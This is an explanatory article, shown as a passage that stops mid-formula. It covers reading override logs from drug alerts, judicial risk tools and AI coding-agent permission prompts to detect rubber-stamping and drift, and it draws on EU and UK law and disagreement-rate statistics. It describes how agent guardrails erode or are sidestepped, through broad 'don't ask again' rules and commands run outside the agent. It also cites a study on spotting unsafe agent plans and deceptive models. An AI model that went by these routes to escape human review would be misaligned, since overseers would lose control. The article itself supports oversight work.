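# Reading Override Logs for Rubber-Stamping and for the Gradual Erosion of AI Guardrails

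## What an override log is and the two problems it can reveal

An override log records whether people follow or override an automated system's recommendations, warnings and blocks. Hospitals collect these records from drug alerts, and courts collect them when a judge has to explain an order that goes against a risk score. Software teams can now collect them from AI coding agents, which write and test software by running commands on a developer's computer. A single entry reveals very little, but many entries together can reveal two problems: people approving without looking, and exceptions accumulating until a safety rule no longer restricts anyone.

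Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, provides a typical entry. In its manual mode it stops before many commands and asks the user for permission. Suppose it wants to run `npm test`, which starts a project's test suite. The prompt that Anthropic shows in its permissions guide offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands beginning with `npm test`; yes, and switch to automatic review; and no. If the user picks the plain yes, and the team has turned on event logging, Claude Code exports a record with these fields among others (the time here is invented):

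```
event.name:       tool_decision
event.timestamp:  2026-11-12T14:03:27Z
tool_name:        Bash
decision:         accept
source:           user_temporary
```

The `Bash` tool runs shell commands. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, `user_temporary` means that the user approved a shell command once, and that the approval doesn't cover later commands.

The permission prompt is a guardrail, meaning a rule or check that stops, limits or questions an action by an AI system or its user. The user's approval is an exception because it allows an action that the guardrail would otherwise have stopped. It is also an override, a recorded decision in which a person sets aside an automated system's recommendation, warning or block. "Override" is the broader term because it also covers cases with no guardrail, such as a judge departing from a recommendation based on a risk score.

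When a coding agent proposes a command and the permission check holds it up, a user who clicks yes overrides the check, even though the agent asked for the approval. Someone who counts refusals as the overrides will get the opposite number from the same log, so a coding agent's "override rate" can't be interpreted until whoever reports it explains which click it counts. The log also has to include the cases in which the person went along with the system, because the rate can't be calculated without them.

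Rubber-stamping is approving without a review that could have changed the decision, so even a correct approval can be a rubber stamp. The developer who accepted `npm test` was very probably right to do so, but was still rubber-stamping if they would also have accepted a command to delete the project.

Policy drift happens when accumulated exceptions move practice away from a written rule without anyone deciding to change the rule. For example, a team's handbook might require a person to check every shell command. One developer saves a "don't ask again" rule for tests, another saves one for installing packages, and eventually someone saves one for the whole Python interpreter, which can run nearly anything. The handbook still requires every command to be checked. Drift needs its own name because careful people can produce it, and each of these developers may have thought hard before saving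 a rule. One way it happens is through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to accept breaches of its own standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

### Why organizations put a person there

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to sufficiently reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. The basic reason for oversight is that technical safeguards don't remove all risk. Lawyers have further reasons for it. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), lists accountability and human autonomy among the possible aims, alongside risk reduction.

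Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers the ability of a high-risk system's overseers to "disregard, override or reverse the output", according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard on which every regime relies. It adds that having a person approve each case is the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

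For coding agents, the reason to involve a person is more practical. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user wants, including which files are off limits. No model can recover information that nobody gave it. Wang, Li and Tian add that a second AI model checking the first is vulnerable to the same attack, because an attacker who can plant instructions for one can try to plant them for the other.

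Practice has since moved partly in the other direction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would send commands to a classifier, an AI model that blocks dangerous actions, with manual approval returning after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic argues that people click through prompts by reflex, so the human check is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues' point still holds on the question of what the user wants, but it is less persuasive on who should inspect commands when there are hundreds a day.

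Gaube and colleagues worry most about oversight that creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also distinguish overseers who correct single outputs as they appear from those who look at aggregate data over days or weeks and then change the system, the task or the organization. Reading an override log is the second kind of oversight. A hospital pharmacist, a court administrator or a security team might do it, and they would be studying the review process as much as the AI.

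### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can arise because people miss the cues that would have pointed to an error, or because they take the system's judgment to be better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial for nurses, explains that the bias leads people both to follow bad advice and to fail to act when the system raises no alert. In Limongi's example of the second error, a new nurse puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had flagged nothing. An alert log would have no entry for that patient.

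Alert fatigue pushes people the other way. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, describes busy workers who become desensitized to safety alerts and then ignore them or respond badly. This happens partly because there are so many alerts and partly because most alerts in hospital ordering systems have no clinical consequence, so clinicians *should* ignore most of them. The harm comes when they also ignore the dangerous ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the mechanism as habit, in which clinicians who have seen enough false alarms override alerts automatically, even when the warning is true.

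Limongi calls the two conditions sides of the same coin, which is a fair description for anyone designing a ward's software. Both come from limited attention under time pressure, but they produce opposite patterns in an override log.

### Three kinds of log

The marks depend on whether the system recommends a decision, warns against one, or holds an action until a person releases it.

| Kind of log | What counts as an override | What inattention looks like | What drift looks like |
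|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (a risk score for a judge) | The judge decides differently from what the tool recommended | Almost no overrides; the judge adopts one recommendation after another | Departures gather in one type of case until the court's written guidance no longer describes its practice |
| Warnings (a drug alert) | The prescriber goes ahead despite the alert | Almost nothing but overrides; serious alerts go as quickly as trivial ones | A ward routinely dismisses an alert that hospital policy still tells it to heed |
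| Permission prompts (an AI agent asking to run a command) | The user says yes and lets the command past the check | Almost nothing but approvals, one click at a time | "Don't ask again" rules spread, and fewer commands reach a person |

Drift is hardest to define for judges. According to a case summary from the New Jersey Courts, recommendations from the state's pretrial risk tool do not replace judicial discretion, and trial judges make the final decision on release after considering other relevant details. A single departure therefore breaks no rule, and a high departure rate (the share of cases in which a judge or official decides differently from the tool) may be what the legislature intended. Departures become drift when a court has adopted guidance on how to use the tool and its judges have stopped following it without anybody saying so.

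The column on inattention is the easiest to misread, because inattention can either add overrides to a log or keep them out. A tired judge who signs what the tool recommended adds no override, while a tired doctor who clicks past an alert adds one. Both did what let them continue working with the least effort, and the system's designers had decided what that would be. Anyone opening an unfamiliar log should first find out which response takes the least effort, because inattentive users will mostly choose it.

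The law sometimes makes overriding a recommendation more work than following it. Under the statutes of New Jersey (2021), a court whose release order contradicts the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the document that authorizes the release. An order that follows the recommendation needs no such explanation. Limongi objects to this sort of arrangement in hospitals, arguing that demanding a justification for every disagreement teaches staff that agreeing is easier. The objection is a good one, but dropping the requirement would also remove the part of the record that lets a later reader assess whether an override made sense, even if it left judges freer to disagree.

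A single threshold for override rates works badly across different settings. Suppose the rate is 5 percent. In a court, that could reflect a careful judge with a good tool or a judge who barely opens the file. In a hospital, it means that prescribers obeyed 95 of every 100 alerts. If most of those alerts were as inconsequential as AHRQ PSNet describes, doctors were changing sound prescriptions in response to them, which looks like automation bias. For a coding agent, it means the user refused 19 of every 20 commands, so the agent can hardly have finished anything.

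If the override rate is 95 percent instead, the court has almost abandoned its tool. The hospital may have alert fatigue, bad alerts that doctors are sensibly overriding, or some of each. The developer may have been reading every command or none of them. No rule about "low" or "high" rates holds across all three, and even within one of them, a careful reviewer's override rate would depend on how often the system is wrong.

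It is also a mistake to treat an override as a fault in itself. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* states that an override is an action taken in response to an alert, not a synonym for fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. The alert may have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have known of an exception that the software could not represent.

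### How one permission log can show both problems

Unusually, a permission log can show both rubber-stamping and drift, because the menu offers two kinds of approval. A plain yes approves one action, while "Yes, and don't ask again" creates a standing exception, a rule that lets all similar future actions pass without anyone being asked.

Rubber-stamping is found among the plain yeses. Wang and colleagues describe users turning into "OK-button machines", since one request to reorganize code can set off dozens of prompts. Even users who read the prompts often find them hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, though approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*,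 advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

The standing exceptions work differently. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves a rule in a settings file at the project's root, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that project. The log records the choice as `user_permanent`. In the ordinary interactive program, it records every later command that matches the rule as `config`, which means the software decided without asking. A `config` entry is therefore not a sign that the user was inattentive at that moment.

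A rule can also cover more than its author expected. Devbox is a tool that runs other commands inside a prepared environment, so a rule allowing `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder and everything under it. Wang and colleagues complain that "always allow" clicks only ever widen the boundary, with no principled way to shrink it. That is a little too strong for Claude Code, where approvals of file edits lapse when the session ends, users can delete saved rules, and a rule that denies a command or requires confirmation takes precedence over one that allows it. Still, someone has to remember to prune saved shell rules, which include no reminder to do so.

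The two problems reinforce each other. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, so the fatigue that makes users approve prompts reflexively later leads them to create standing exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that many users had set up blanket rules for convenience while approving by hand. If those rules had stayed active, the commands most capable of doing damage would have bypassed the new classifier, so auto mode suspends the broadest rules.

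Standing exceptions also distort the figures for the prompts that remain. Suppose a developer answers 50 prompts a day and refuses one, a refusal rate of 2 percent. Thirty of the 50 are for test commands, and the developer saves a rule that approves them automatically. The next day the agent does the same work, but only 20 prompts appear. The developer again refuses one, so the refusal rate rises to 5 percent. Someone looking only at the answered prompts would conclude that the developer had become more than twice as vigilant, even though 30 commands ran without anyone reviewing them.

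## What the log records and what it misses

The developer in the last example looked more vigilant only because 30 commands were no longer counted. A reader can catch that kind of mistake only if the log records enough detail about each decision and someone has worked out which decisions were never logged.

### The fields a log needs

| Field | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
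| Case | An identifier for the decision, with the input the system used | How many separate decisions did people make, and about what? |
| System version | The version of the model or rules, and of the written policy in force | Did the reviewers change, or did the system? |
| Output shown | The recommendation or warning as it appeared on screen | What was the reviewer responding to? |
| Reviewer | A name or a stable code | Does the pattern come from one person or from everyone? |
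| Time shown and time decided | Two separate timestamps | Could the reviewer have read it? |
| Action | Accepted, changed, refused, or saved as a standing exception | Was this an override? |
| Reason | Why the reviewer overrode the system | What did the reviewer know that the system didn't? |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient, defendant or software | Did the decision turn out well? |

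The case field should identify a decision, because one decision can set off several alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. A doctor who wants to prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, has to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software may warn about duplicate drugs several times. Counting each alert separately would turn the doctor's one choice into several overrides.

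*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats a log as defective if it doesn't record the system version. A log used to study drift needs the version of the written policy just as much. If a hospital relaxes its policy in March, what looks like a breach in April may comply with the new policy.

The reviewer field can be hard to fill. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that spent about 32 person-hours setting up Langfuse, an open-source program that traces AI applications. The company could then inspect each call to its language model, but the log identified only the customer organization, not the person there who checked the result. Nobody could use such a log to tell whether carelessness was limited to one reviewer or common across a department. Adding names would mean changing the login system and could conflict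 with data privacy. A code that only an auditor can match to a name would be a reasonable compromise.

Existing checklists tend to omit the last rows of the table. *ComplianceAtlas* checks for a system identifier, timestamp, input, output, operator and risk flags, which would let someone reconstruct what the system did but not whether the operator agreed. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software-security organization, that approval logs include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision. Neither list includes the reason or the later outcome. The outcome is usually stored in another database and may be recorded months later, so the two sets of records need a shared case number.

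### How the denominator changes the rate

Suppose a hospital's software generates 1,000 alerts in a week. A filter hides 600 minor ones, and doctors see the other 400. They override 360 and change the order for the other 40. A pharmacist then reviews all 400 and concludes that 50 warranted a change. The doctors had changed 30 of those 50 orders and overridden the alert for the other 20.

| Denominator | Alerts | Overrides | Rate |
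|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts fired | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| Alerts displayed | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Alerts that called for action | 50 | 20 | 40% |

All three rates are correct. The first depends heavily on the filter. If the hospital deletes the 600 hidden alerts from its software, the rate rises from 36 to 90 percent even though the doctors behave the same way. The second describes what doctors face on an ordinary day, so it is the one to use when studying alert fatigue. Only the third measures how often doctors dismissed a warning they should have heeded. It also takes the most work, because someone has to judge the alerts that doctors obeyed as well as the ones they overrode. In this example, the pharmacist would also find ten orders that doctors had changed unnecessarily, a possible sign of automation bias.

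A different denominator can even reverse a comparison. Alsaidan and colleagues counted every medication order and alert at the Riyadh hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of about 4.4 million alerts. The study's counts give this split between outpatients and inpatients:

| | Outpatients | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Medications ordered | 4,251,481 | 862,829 |
| Alerts | 1,652,434 | 2,794,296 |
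| Overrides | 1,616,437 | 2,615,306 |
| Overrides per 100 alerts | 97.8 | 93.6 |
| Overrides per 100 orders | 38 | 303 |

Doctors overrode a slightly larger share of alerts for outpatients. But they overrode about eight times as often per order for inpatients, because the average inpatient order set off more than three alerts.

Two clinical pharmacists also checked 307 of the overridden alerts against patients' records and judged 244 of the overrides (79.5 percent) appropriate. They did not check any alerts that doctors had followed, so their work can't give the third kind of rate.

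The 79.5 percent also doesn't represent the log as a whole, because the sample included similar numbers of most types of alert. Duplicate-drug warnings made up four-fifths of all alerts but only 37 of the 307 in the sample. Allergy warnings, for which the pharmacists approved the fewest overrides, were rare in the log but common in the sample. Weighting each type by its actual share of overrides raises the figure to about 87 percent, though that estimate depends mostly on the 37 duplicate-drug warnings.

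### What doctors gave as reasons

The Riyadh hospitals let doctors override any alert, but the software required them to choose a reason from a menu and offered a box for free text. Doctors left the menu on "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7 percent of overridden alerts. For another 43.3 percent they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Roughly four in five overrides therefore have no usable explanation.

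Doctors typed something in the box for 13,461 overrides, less than 0.5 percent of the total. Of those entries, 68 percent were meaningless characters, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Some of the more specific reasons are doubtful too. Doctors chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so they gave that reason for other kinds of alerts at least 19,510 times.

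The pharmacists agreed with most of the overrides they checked, so a blank or meaningless reason doesn't show that the doctors weren't thinking. A doctor can have a sound reason and not want to type it for the tenth time that morning, which makes the entry better evidence about the form than about the decision.

Only about one override in a thousand came with a meaningful comment, but those comments were useful. One doctor explained that a patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, so the doctor had issued all the prescriptions together. Anyone trying to fix the duplicate-drug alert would want to know that. Instead of "physician approved override", which nobody can check against a patient's record, a better menu would offer reasons that a later reader could check, such as "the patient has taken this drug before without a reaction".

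### What never reaches the log

People can avoid a check altogether. A developer whose coding agent stops at a permission prompt can copy the command into another window and run it there. The agent's log will then show a refusal, or nothing, although the command ran. A doctor might similarly write a prescription by hand, although the Riyadh hospitals ended handwritten prescriptions in 2015. To find these workarounds, a reviewer has to compare the log with a record that the system doesn't produce, such as the pharmacy's list of what it dispensed.

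Altered inputs are harder to detect. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with a tool that recommends rejecting an applicant. The officer re-enters the income with overtime included, and the tool recommends approval. The log now records the officer's disagreement as agreement. Keeping every run of a case, instead of only the last one, would preserve the first recommendation and the change that reversed it. Many such changes are honest corrections, and a single one proves little, but an officer whose corrections nearly always produce an approval deserves a closer look.

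An organization can also switch a check off. After May 2016 the Riyadh hospitals deactivated an alert that suggested giving a drug by mouth instead of by injection. It had fired 23,345 times in less than a year, and doctors had overridden it 97.8 percent of the time. The pharmacists judged all 18 of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate, so dropping the alert may well have been sensible. But its removal meant that Alsaidan and colleagues could not compare its override rate across years, and anyone watching only the total number of overrides could have mistaken the removal for a change in the doctors' behavior. A log should therefore come with a list of the dates when each check was on.

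Standing exceptions remove decisions from the log in a similar way, but any user may be able to create one. Each exception stops some prompts, so the log records fewer human decisions as the guardrail gets weaker. A reader could easily take the smaller number of entries as a good sign, and it might be one if the agent has started proposing fewer risky commands.

To tell the difference, a team needs a register of standing exceptions that lists who created each one, when, and what it covers, along with a count of the actions that passed under it. Teams that collect Claude Code's `config` entries can make this count. They can then divide that count by all the actions the agent took, including those no person saw, so that saved rules don't shrink the denominator.

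### What EU law requires

The AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk, including recruitment tools, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. These events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, or support monitoring by the provider that developed the system or by the deployer, the organization that uses it.

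Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a recruitment tool, the Article doesn't list the reviewer, the action or the reason.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The Article does not itself require a record of each override.

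The text of *Article 19* on activeMind.legal requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Six months is long enough to investigate a recent complaint but too short to study drift. An organization that deletes its logs on that schedule could compare one quarter with the next and still miss a rule that weakened gradually over two years.

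None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the dates now in force:

- **December 2, 2027** for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and remote biometric identification.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.
- **August 2, 2030** for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the duties begin. Other existing systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

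Researchers disagree about how much Article 12 demands. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and errors does not satisfy the Article when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes recording each point where a person exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads the Article more narrowly, arguing that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but be useless as evidence of effective oversight under Article 14.

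The narrower view fits the wording better, because the legislators required the names of human verifiers only for biometric identification. An organization that expects to defend its oversight would still want the fuller record.

According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), the law requires traceability but doesn't specify a data model, so each designer derives one from the legal text. A European standard for AI logging may eventually fill this gap. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that the public enquiry on the draft ran until August 20, 2026.

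### What regulators treat as token review

Under UK data protection law, a rubber-stamped decision counts as "solely automated" because no person was meaningfully involved in it. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that significant decisions of this kind have carried specific safeguards since February 5, 2026, including the right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Those safeguards don't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced it, so organizations have a motive to overstate their reviewers' involvement.

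In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tests whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO found that most employers using automated recruitment tools thought their managers met this standard, but its evidence indicated that, in practice, the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

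In one ICO case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. So a manager can review some candidates properly and rubber-stamp others in the same afternoon with the same tool.

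Average review times hide this. If the manager spends five minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is about a minute per candidate, which looks tolerable. The problem is visible only if the log stores the score the manager saw alongside the time taken.

A later appeal doesn't make up for an inadequate original review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, in which a person reconsiders a solely automated decision on request. Both must be more than a token gesture. A log should record them separately, because a reversal on appeal doesn't show that anyone paid attention during the original review.

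The details may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft from March 31, 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in November. AI agents may get more specific treatment. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a call for evidence that will feed into a statutory code covers logging, among other subjects.

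*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor that offers no legal interpretation, calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions. It calls oversight "effective" when that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Reviewers can't establish that oversight was effective from a log that doesn't record outcomes.

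The paper also warns against assuming that overseers have the authority to decide, or a suitable mechanism for overriding the system. If they lack either, the log will contain few overrides even if they review carefully. Before drawing conclusions from a low override rate, an auditor should try an override from a reviewer's screen.

### A proposed standard record

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a common format for recording how experts respond to AI advice, so that institutions can look for patterns across thousands of cases. The format has eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, the AI's justification, the risk level, two scores, whether the expert overrode the conclusion, and the corrected answer. One score measures how well the conclusion fits the institution's policy, and the other measures how well evidence supports the justification. A second AI model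 assigns both scores and fills in most of the other fields, so experts have no forms to complete.

In Tempest-Walters's hypothetical example, a lender's AI recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The conclusion fits the lending policy, but the evidence score is low because employment history predicts default poorly once income stability is taken into account. The interface flags the case, and the expert overrides the AI and tells it about the applicant's recovery from a past bankruptcy. The AI then recommends conditional approval, which the record stores as the corrected answer.

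The corrected answer is the best part of the proposal because a yes-or-no override field would show that the expert disagreed with the rejection, but not whether the expert wanted approval, a smaller loan or more documents. Tempest-Walters would also stamp each record with the policy version in force, so a reader can tell drift from a deliberate change in the rules.

The format has serious gaps for detecting rubber-stamping. None of the eight fields records who the reviewer was or how long the review took. The justification comes from the AI, so the log shows the expert's own reason only to the extent that the corrected answer reflects it. The override field is "no" whenever the expert accepts the output, even if they did not check it.

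The scoring is also largely unproven. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular, and would require the judge to agree substantially with human experts before anyone relied on it. In a small trial on published data, the judge reproduced its scores across two runs. This shows consistency, but the judge could have made the same errors both times.

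## How many overrides to expect from a careful reviewer

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that recommends granting or refusing each claim, and the log shows that one official overrides 2 percent of its recommendations. To judge whether that is suspiciously low, an auditor needs to know how often a careful official would disagree with the tool. The auditor can make a first estimate from two accuracy figures.

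### The expected rate of disagreement

Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right about a claim, and *h* the probability that the official, working alone, is right. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that the official is no likelier to be wrong on the claims the AI gets wrong, they disagree at the rate

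*d* = *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)

The first term covers claims where only the AI is right, and the second covers claims where only the official is right. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the official 90 percent, the terms are 9.5 and 4.5 percent, so *d* is 14 percent. An official who decided every claim independently would disagree with the tool on about one claim in seven.

The formula also works for warnings if *a* is the share of alerts that should be heeded. In the earlier hospital example, a pharmacist concluded that 50 of the 400 displayed alerts warranted a change, so *a* is 12.5 percent. A doctor who judges 90 percent of the alerts correctly would override about 80 percent of the 400.

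Independence is usually too generous an assumption, because a claim with a missing page or a confusing history is hard for everyone. When both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree. If *s* is the share of cases that both get wrong, the general formula is

*d* = (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) − 2*s*

In the benefits office, *s* is 0.5 percent if the official's errors are independent of the AI's, so *d* is again 14 percent. If the official also makes every error the AI makes, *s* rises to 5 percent and *d* falls to 5 percent.

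Researchers who compare human and machine vision measure this overlap with error consistency, or κ. It is zero when two observers agree only as often as expected from their accuracies, and one when they agree on every case. Multiplying the independent value of *d* by (1 − κ) gives the actual disagreement rate. *LAION-C* (2025), a vision benchmark, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people. In the benefits office, those values would lower *d* from 14 percent to between 8 and 12 percent.

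Human and AI errors also overlap on tasks closer to AI oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. Exactly one of the two was right on 28 percent of the questions, compared with the 46 percent expected if their errors were independent. The same proportional reduction would lower the benefits office's figure to about 8.5 percent. This is only a rough guide, since Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found difficult, and the overlap may differ for an office's routine claims.

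Shared errors lower the disagreement rate less when errors are rare. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where a clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases, an AI model in 7.5 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. That is 2.1 times as many shared errors as independence predicts, which is worrying if the hospital relies on one to catch the other's mistakes. But if each case had only two possible answers, the disagreement rate would be 14 percent, compared with 15.6 percent under independence.

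### Estimating how many approvals went unread

Now suppose the official approves a share *q* of the recommendations without reading the claims, and decides the rest independently. Disagreements can appear only among the claims the official reads, so the override rate in the log, *r*, is

*r* = (1 − *q*)*d*, which rearranges to *q* = 1 − *r*/*d*

With *r* at 2 percent and *d* at 14 percent, *q* is about 86 percent, so the official appears to have read only one claim in seven. The estimate of *q* depends heavily on *d*, falling to 76 percent if *d* is 8.5 percent and to 60 percent if *d* is 5 percent.

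The calculation also assumes that the official skips claims at random. A busy official is more likely to skip the ones that look easy, and the formula then underestimates the share left unread. Suppose the official reads only a fifth of the claims, but that fifth contains half of all the potential disagreements. The override rate would be 7 percent, and the formula would put the unread share at 50 percent instead of the true 80 percent.

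The formula also assumes that officials stick to their first opinion, which pushes the estimate up. A sensible official who disagrees with a good tool will often look again and conclude that the tool was right. Of the 14 disagreements in every 100 claims, the AI is right in 9.5 and the official in 4.5. An official who overrode the tool at every disagreement would have 90 percent accuracy, worse than the 95 percent the tool achieves alone. If the official knew only these two averages, the best policy would be never to override.

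Officials usually do have more information, because some disagreements are clear-cut. An official who could always tell who was right would override only 4.5 percent of recommendations and reach 99.5 percent accuracy. With *r* at 4.5 percent and *d* at 14 percent, the formula would wrongly indicate that this ideal reviewer left 68 percent of the claims unread. If the baseline is 4.5 percent instead, the estimated share of claims skipped by the official with the 2 percent override rate falls from 86 percent to about 56 percent.

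*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the best general strategy for a person working with a yes-or-no detector, which is to require less evidence to answer yes when the detector outputs yes and more when it outputs no. A reviewer who follows this rule will override the detector less often than one who ignores its output, without being any less careful.

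People who see AI advice seem to drop correct disagreements along with mistaken ones. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, committees of these raters were right 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for unassisted committees. On questions Sonnet got right, the assisted committees' accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher. The comparison was observational, so the advice may not explain the whole difference, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't attribute every missing override to sensible learning.

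### Measuring disagreement with blind review

An organization can measure *d* directly instead of guessing at *a* and *h*. It draws a random sample of past cases, hides the AI's recommendation and the original decision, and asks a reviewer to decide each case. The share of answers that differ from the AI's is *d*, which already accounts for errors the reviewer and the AI share. The organization doesn't need to establish the right answers first, and the reviewer can't rubber-stamp the recommendation because it is hidden.

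A modest sample is enough for a useful estimate. If a blind review of 400 claims finds 56 disagreements, *d* is 14 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.4 points. For an official who overrides 2 percent, the estimated unread share is then between 81 and 89 percent, without allowing for what the official learns from the advice.

To make that allowance, a third person can decide the 56 disputed claims without knowing which answer came from the AI. If this person sides with the blind reviewer on 18 of them, the AI's answer was worth overriding on 4.5 percent of all claims. A careful official who considers the AI's advice should have an override rate closer to 4.5 percent than to 14 percent.

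The AI also must not see the human's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis of a randomized trial, covering 58 cases, in which a language model reproduced every diagnosis the clinician listed in 48 percent of cases when it answered second and 3 percent when it answered first. A language model that has read the reviewer's notes may therefore agree with the reviewer for reasons unrelated to the case.

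Amoei and colleagues propose a more ambitious audit, in which a hospital records the clinician's unaided judgment, runs the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard. This measures how often both are wrong on the same case, which blind review alone can't do, but it needs a much larger sample. They suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, and treating the result as inconclusive if the margin of error spans that limit. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

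### Why approval rates can rank reviewers backwards

A coding agent that asks for permission is always proposing to go ahead, so a user who disagrees refuses. Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands. The first refuses 90 percent of the dangerous commands and 0.5 percent of the safe ones. The second refuses only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and 3 percent of the safe ones.

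The first developer approves about 99.1 percent of the prompts, and the second about 97 percent. A manager who took a lower approval rate as a sign of care would rank the second developer higher, even though the first catches four more dangerous commands. Nearly all the prompts are safe, so most of the second developer's refusals are mistakes, and the four extra catches barely change the first developer's approval rate.

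The second developer is a composite of two figures from Anthropic. Paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in an experiment, and users in ordinary work refuse 3 percent of all prompts. The example uses 3 percent as a rough substitute for the rate of wrong refusals, though some of those users' refusals must have been right. It illustrates a possible case and doesn't show how a typical developer performs.

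Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing how people pick out something important from a background of irrelevant cases, uses two rates instead of one. Here a hit is a dangerous command that the developer refuses, and a false alarm is a safe command that the developer refuses. From the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate

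- sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)
- threshold: *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

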